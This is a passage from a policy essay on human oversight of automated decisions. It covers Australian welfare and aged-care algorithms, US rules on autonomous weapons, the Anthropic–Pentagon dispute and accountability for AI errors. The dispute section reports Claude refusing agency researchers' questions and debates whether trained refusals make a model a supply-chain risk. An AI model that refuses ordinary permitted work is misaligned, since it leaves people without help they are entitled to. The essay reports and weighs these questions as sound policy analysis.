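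The Senate had already passed an opposition bill to restore the override, although the governing Labor Party voted against it. In July, Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the minister, Sam Rae, had instead promised a new layer of human intervention. The government now expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, according to *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026).

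Review is a weaker safeguard than letting the assessor override the tool, because a frail person has to get a bad result and then challenge it. But the government presumably wants people with the same needs to get the same help wherever they live, and assessors who can overrule the tool freely may differ widely. The department could let assessors override the tool but require them to record a reason, then publish how often they do it and why. If half the overrides concerned one illness, that would be good evidence that the tool handles it badly.

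### Green's objection

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that giving assessors the power to overrule an algorithm often achieves little and can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found three main approaches: banning solely automated decisions, requiring that a person keep discretion, and requiring that the person's contribution be "meaningful".

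Green's argument starts from research suggesting that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. They follow wrong advice, reject right advice and bring in their own biases. Green then argues that requiring oversight makes a faulty system look safe, because a person will supposedly catch the errors. This lets an agency adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise justify. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer, who had little chance of preventing it.

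Green would reverse the burden of proof. At present an agency can usually adopt an algorithm if it adds a human overseer, and critics have to show that the oversight doesn't work. Under Green's proposal, the agency would first have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and give evidence that its planned oversight will work. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

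The Ombudsman's 2017 report on Robodebt is a good example of the second step, although he was investigating a whole department rather than approving individual cases. His conclusion made the scheme look lawful and helped ministers defend it for two more years.

Green's remedy is less certain to have worked. Elected ministers did approve Robodebt, but the proposal they considered left out the income averaging. Approval is of little use if an agency can hide the rule it wants approved, so the agency would have to publish the calculation and a few worked examples. If the invented woman's case had been one of them, anyone who had done casual work would have seen the flaw.

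The proposal could also block systems that are better than what they replace. Agency staff make errors too, and few agencies measure them. If an algorithm wrongly refuses 3% of claims and nobody knows that officers wrongly refuse 6%, requiring proof only for the algorithm would keep the worse method in place. The agency should have to test both the algorithm and its officers on the same cases.

### What experiments with professionals found

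The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers stop an AI from discriminating, which is one of the hopes behind Article 14. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI programmed to be fair or one that discriminated. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one.

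In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override. The result supports Green, at least for discrimination. It may also be too much to expect a reviewer who sees one case at a time to catch discrimination. If an AI rejects 30% of women and 20% of equally qualified men, each rejection can look reasonable. A caseworker can't see the pattern because it appears only across hundreds of cases, which an auditor can count.

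Experiments on civil servants are less discouraging. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three studies in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second study, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, but the civil servants in the third did not. The civil servants took part soon after a childcare-benefit scandal, which may have made them more careful. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using an algorithm. The studies compared two sources of advice, so they do not show how often officials catch a wrong recommendation.

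The best evidence against Green's first step comes from real work in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about possible child abuse decide which ones to investigate. Software shows them a risk score, and for a time a fault made it display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

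*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) found that following the same county's algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children. With the staff's decisions, the gap was 9 points. The difference shows that staff did more than copy the algorithm's score, though it does not prove that each decision was better.

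These staff had heard the caller, so they had information the software lacked. They also had the authority to disagree with it, though doing so took some effort. The professionals in the European experiment had little besides the file and the recommendation. That difference probably explains more than whether the reviewers were officials, and an agency can address it.

### Why keep human review

Advance testing cannot find every error. If 1% of an agency's debt notices are wrong because of unusual circumstances, a sample of 200 will contain about two wrong notices, and they may have nothing in common. The agency might reasonably go ahead with the system, but 100 people in every 10,000 would need an official to review their case. An official can notice that two employers with similar names are one company, or that a claimant was in hospital when the letter arrived.

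Appeals also give people outside the agency a way to challenge the rule. Robodebt ended because individuals went to court. Tribunal members had identified the flaw earlier, so human review worked in a narrow sense, but the agency treated each decision as a correction to one case. In one of the 2019 court cases, it recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. Green's concern about legitimacy applies strongly to such appeals, because a government can point to the people who won while it keeps charging everyone else.

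The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a system for bringing important tribunal decisions to senior officials and a public, accessible record of first-level decisions. For automated decisions, it recommended a clear path to review, a plain explanation of how each process works, and publication of the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can check them. It also suggested a body with the power to audit such systems. These measures would direct attention to the rule behind a decision as well as the individual case, and they would apply to simple formulas that the European and American AI rules leave out.

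Some people would keep human review even if it caught few errors, because they believe a state should not take someone's income without hearing them. That is a reason to let the person speak to an official who can change the result, since they are not heard when an official merely signs off on a process they never see. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) treats transparency and accessible review as essential alongside human oversight.

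Australia still had no general legal framework for automated decisions in November 2026. Its Attorney-General's Department had finished consulting the public in January 2025 but had given no date for a draft, according to Báo Mới's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026). In September, the member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when a system has made a decision about them, explain the basis for it and guarantee a right to review. The woman in the invented example would need all three. In its Robodebt notices, the agency did not explain how it had calculated the debt. Her claim contained no mistakes, but even if she had known she could appeal, she would not have known that the debt came from someone dividing her wages by 26.

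## Who sets the limits for military AI, and who answers for the result

Someone who wrongly loses a benefit can appeal and may get the money back. The victim of a mistaken missile strike can't, so most of the checks on a weapon have to come before anyone uses it. In the United States, the main check on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense wrote for itself. (Since September 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War.)

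### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, although news reports often say it does. It puts them through a review by senior officials, on top of the ordinary review for weapons. The Congressional Research Service describes the procedure, which works like this:

1. Before formal development starts, three people must approve the weapon: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second most senior military officer, and the under secretary for research and engineering.
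2. Testers check that the weapon works in realistic conditions and keeps within its limits on time and place.
3. Before troops receive the weapon, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.
4. In an "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

A working group advises these officials. It includes the department's top lawyer and its director of operational testing, but a weapon can pass the senior review without approval from either of them. The officials could go ahead even if the director thought the tests were inadequate.

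Congress has no vote in the procedure, but it has passed three laws that require the department to keep it informed. The defence secretary must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. The department must also notify Congress of every waiver, and report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The waiver notices are especially useful because officials are most likely to accept a weapon with little testing when the need is urgent.

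These reports go to Congress rather than the public. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed any lethal autonomous weapons, so outsiders have little way of knowing whether the reviewers have ever rejected one.

### Judgment and control

The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is a weaker requirement than human control. The hypothetical commander who sends a drone to hunt for tanks until evening uses judgment in deciding where, when and why to send it, which might satisfy the directive. But if families appear on the road while the enemy is jamming the drone's radio, nobody can control the attack.

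The US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, because the right amount of human judgment differs between weapons, settings and even the functions of one weapon. That is sensible, but it gives a reviewer little of a standard to test a weapon against. An engineer can check whether a weapon has a stop button, but the three officials have to agree on what counts as "appropriate".

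Two of the directive's firmer requirements would have helped the Patriot crews of 2003. The department must train operators to understand what the system can and can't do in realistic conditions, and the system's display must be easy for trained operators to understand.

In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, announced new targeting tools and said the department was "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In the directive's sense of "judgment", the department could keep that promise even with a weapon that picks its own targets, as long as a commander had judged when and where to release it.

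### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, from several suppliers, and replaces a memorandum from the previous administration. Its main instructions on limits and control are:

- The defense secretary must update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year.
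- AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.
- No company may have the ability to disable a system that troops depend on, to prevent its use, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval.
- Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, although an agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year.
- Within 120 days, officials must submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security.

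The deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text still seems to apply. If the department has changed it without a public announcement, the defence committees should know under the 30-day notification rule.

The memorandum says little about what the update should contain. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, but doesn't say whether to keep the senior review. Just Security proposes keeping and updating the directive's definitions, since people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

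The update could also settle what "controllable" means for weapons. The memorandum defines it as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. A drone that loses radio contact does not meet this definition if monitoring and correction must be possible throughout a mission, but almost any drone meets it if correcting the software after the drone returns is enough.

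The memorandum's section on accountability makes commanders and agency heads answer for respecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, and for avoiding ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. It doesn't mention who answers for a mistaken strike, though the memorandum's introduction praises an "unbroken chain of command and accountability". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, calls the references to constitutional rights "lip service". The memorandum also states that it gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

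### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services, usually for one region or kind of mission.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to reach "initial operational capability" by 1 October. The Pentagon needs a law from Congress to set up the command. If Congress doesn't pass one, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo.

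The command's job is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, and Hegseth wants it to have powers like those of a military service. It would therefore be under pressure to field weapons fast, which is a good reason to keep the people who approve those weapons outside it. But a single headquarters could do things that scattered drone units can't, such as pool their test records or set one cap on engagements for every drone that runs the same software.

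### Anthropic's two exceptions

A directive binds the department that wrote it. In 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, which makes Claude, over whether a supplier could also set limits on military AI.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for military work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, while discussing a new use of Claude, the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered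 the department to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

The two sides met on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, shutting it out of defence work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that a company whose product is essential under the second is a danger to national security.

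Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out, so the military could still use Claude when the war with Iran began the next day. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo had justified it, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

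### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252 of the code on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
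| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

In the California case, the government backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude. Nobody disputed that the company cannot see the military's prompts, and cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has it. The court found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had imposed the penalties without first giving the company a chance to respond.

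The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, two to one. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority found it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. The majority held that the second law applies even if the supplier intends no harm, while the dissenting judge thought it required such intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that, for the majority, the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain operations even if the company had no further access to the model.

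The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had claimed a possible operation would break its terms. The California order seems to describe the same two incidents, but they look less serious there. In its account, the refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

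On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November.

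Meanwhile, the California injunction blocks the designation under the first law, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts under the second. Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to buy AI on a supplier's terms. The California court said explicitly that the department is free to choose its supplier, and objected to what the department did beyond that.

### Should a supplier set limits?

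The Pentagon's best argument is that a government accountable to voters, rather than a supplier, should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, and Congress can cut off funding, but neither can remove the head of a software company. If the law permits an operation and the chain of command orders it, a supplier has no obvious right to forbid it.

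There is also a practical argument against letting each company set its own limits. Suppose an air-defence network uses software from five companies, each with its own list of forbidden uses. An officer with a minute to decide can't read five contracts. Michael said that in one meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. If that is right, it was a bad proposal, because a missile might arrive before the call ended.

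Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how its model fails. Amodei wrote that the company's training and testing did not show Claude to be safe for either use, and that Claude could not reliably carry out autonomous warfare. A company that makes helicopter engines tells the army how hot they can run, and nobody regards this as taking control of the army. The comparison is imperfect because the army can usually ignore the engine maker and accept the risk. But if an autonomous weapon makes a mistake, civilians who never accepted the risk may die, and a company can reasonably refuse to contribute to those deaths.

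"All lawful uses" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and the department can revise its directive or waive the senior review. The department couldn't change Anthropic's clause on its own. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was not written for what AI can now do with information about Americans.

Technical knowledge supports the limit on weapons better than the one on surveillance. If tests showed that a later model could identify military targets far more reliably than people can, Anthropic would lose much of its case for the weapons limit. A ban on mass surveillance rests mainly on a view about how a democracy should treat its citizens. Engineers have no special authority on that question, and ideally Congress would answer it. Until it does, a company may still decline to help, as it could decline any other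 contract.

The Pentagon's objection is strongest against limits that a supplier applies case by case. It is weaker against a fixed term that both sides agree to before the sale, because planners know about the term in advance and can buy another product for that task. The department can also refuse the term and go elsewhere. Anthropic accepted this, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

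Even a fixed limit in a contract may not restrain the military much. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The clause would have worked only if the department's staff obeyed it or somebody revealed that they hadn't. If one company refuses, another may accept. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department. A supplier's limits can protect its own reputation and conscience, but a rule has to apply to every supplier to limit what the whole military does.

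If a trained tendency to refuse can make a model a supply-chain risk, as the D.C. Circuit's reasoning suggests, suppliers have a reason to train refusals out. Doing so would help a medic who needs a quick answer about nerve gas, but it would also remove a refusal that might have stopped a foolish order. The department already tests each new Claude model before using it. It could test for both kinds of refusal and specify which requests a model must answer and which it should pass to a person.

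### What governments agreed at the United Nations

An international treaty could bind governments as well as their suppliers. The countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the draft limits their experts had written. They agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The experts will draft it and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews, a Turkish news outlet.

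Many governments and officials wanted more. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding agreement by the end of 2026. A month before the conference, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The Red Cross said it regretted that the conference "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. It still wants the bans and restrictions it recommended in 2021.

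The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, and the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, Julien Thorneycroft, called the result a "significant achievement". After more than ten years of talks, this was the first agreement to start work on an instrument. Nakamitsu acknowledged the agreement's limits but said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open".

The Congressional Research Service noted in March that the United States does not currently support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. It prefers non-binding declarations, and by November 2024, 58 states had endorsed its declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Because the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, a few governments can block a treaty that most others want. Any protocol would also bind only the states that accept it.

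Even on schedule, the experts would finish about a year after the Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start work. By then armies may own thousands of weapons that the text would restrict, and they will probably resist having to scrap any. But a late agreement could still help if it led more governments to write down limits on target type, area and time, because people could then ask who had broken them.

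### When nobody seems to be responsible

Suppose an automated gun shoots down a friendly helicopter because its classifier sees an unusual paint pattern and classifies the helicopter as hostile with high confidence. The programmers didn't write the rule that produced that score, the commander had good test results, and the operator had no time to react. Each of them can say, with some justice, that they couldn't have known this would happen.

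In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. We usually hold people responsible for a machine if they can control it and foresee what it will do. He argued that when a machine learns its own rules, its makers and users may no longer be able to do either, so it is unfair to blame them.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the system could behave unpredictably. The commander didn't order the attack and couldn't have predicted it. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because in a just war someone must be able to answer for each death.

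When responsibility is unclear, organisations often blame whoever was nearest. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, an operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation and its makers. The tactical director whom an Army board wanted reprimanded after a Patriot killed Lieutenant Nathan White in 2003 may have been in this position. Several commanders had together set up the arrangement of modes and launchers, which made it harder to assign blame for that arrangement than to reprimand one person.

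### What the law says about commanders

Armies traditionally hold the commander responsible, and the Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine repeats this principle. Command responsibility has a narrower meaning in criminal law. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, military commanders can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

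This doctrine fits machines awkwardly because it assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, which a machine can't do because it has no intentions. A commander who releases a weapon knowing that it can't tell soldiers from civilians could still be directly guilty of making an unlawful attack. But an honest mistake is generally not a war crime, even if it kills many people, so a commander who trusted respectable test results would probably have committed no crime.

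People also make fatal mistakes in war for which nobody goes to prison, and US Central Command said that nobody would face discipline for White's death. Accountability for AI errors should therefore be compared with how armies treat human errors, where accountability is often poor. However, an investigator can ask a soldier why he fired and judge whether the answer was reasonable, while a classifier may produce only a score.

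A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, whatever tools they use, even if no individual is found guilty. It can admit a mistake, compensate the victims' families and change the rule that caused it.

### Holding people to the limits they set

The best reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that people can often foresee how many mistakes a system will make, even when they can't foresee a particular one. A man who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground can't excuse himself by saying that he didn't know which child it would bite. Similarly, the person who decided that the gun had passed enough tests and the person who decided to switch it on near a helicopter route can answer for those decisions.

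Suppose officials approve the gun on the basis that it will fire on no more than 1 in 1,000 friendly aircraft, and it encounters 5,000 in a year. They have accepted an average of up to five mistakes a year, and should be able to explain why protecting the base justified that risk. If there are 12, something has probably changed, because a gun that met the standard would make 12 or more mistakes in a year only about 0.5% of the time. Someone should have been monitoring the gun's mistakes, and that person should have to explain what happened.

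The reply has limits. If the gun makes the five mistakes expected of it, people die even though nobody has broken a rule. The officials who accepted that risk are responsible for accepting it, but they may not deserve punishment. Sparrow's objection therefore still stands for anyone who thinks a particular person must answer for each wrongful death. The reply also fails for a weapon whose error rate nobody has measured. In that case the officials approved the weapon without knowing what risk they were accepting, which is a serious fault in itself.

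Investigators can only hold people to their decisions if they know what those decisions were. For the invented gun, they would need something like this:

| Decision | Who answers for it | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is good enough | Officials who approved the gun or waived the review | Test results, the conditions they covered, and any objections |
| The product is as described | The supplier | Model version, training data, and known faults disclosed to the buyer |
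| The gun may be used here and now | The commander | The written limits, the reasons for them, and the date of the intelligence behind them |
| This shot may go ahead | The operator | What the screen showed, which mode the gun was in, and how many seconds the operator had |
| The gun still works as well as it did | Whoever monitors it | Number of friendly aircraft met, and the correct answer for a sample of cases |

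The operator's record matters as much for clearing people as for blaming them. If the log shows that the operator had 17 seconds and a blurred picture, it is hard to put the blame on the operator, and investigators would have to look at whoever decided that 17 seconds was enough.

Nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many aircraft were encountered. That number is easy to forget because people naturally record accidents and not uneventful approaches. Twelve mistakes in 5,000 encounters suggest a fault, while 12 in 50,000 would be a lower error rate than the officials had been promised.

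The Pentagon already requires some records of this kind for software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. Developers remain accountable for the code, and a person must approve any change AI makes to safety-critical or security-critical parts. The rule covers how teams produce software rather than how a weapon uses it afterwards. The department could extend the idea, but it would also need people to keep the records up to date. In the Accountability Office's survey, three of ten project officials didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment.

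Records also do little for accountability if nobody outside the chain of command can read them. Officials described an outdated record and ignored warnings in the strike on the school in Minab, and investigators can trace both to particular people. But the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, nearly nine months after the strike, so the public couldn't tell whether anyone had answered for these failures.

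A commander has good reasons to keep some of this secret, since an enemy who learned the gun's limits could use them to evade it. The department could instead give the full record to an independent investigator and the defence committees soon after any strike that may have killed civilians, and publish a version without the technical details. Congress could require this by law, as it did with waivers. Officials who approve a weapon would then know that someone outside the department may later read what they signed and why.
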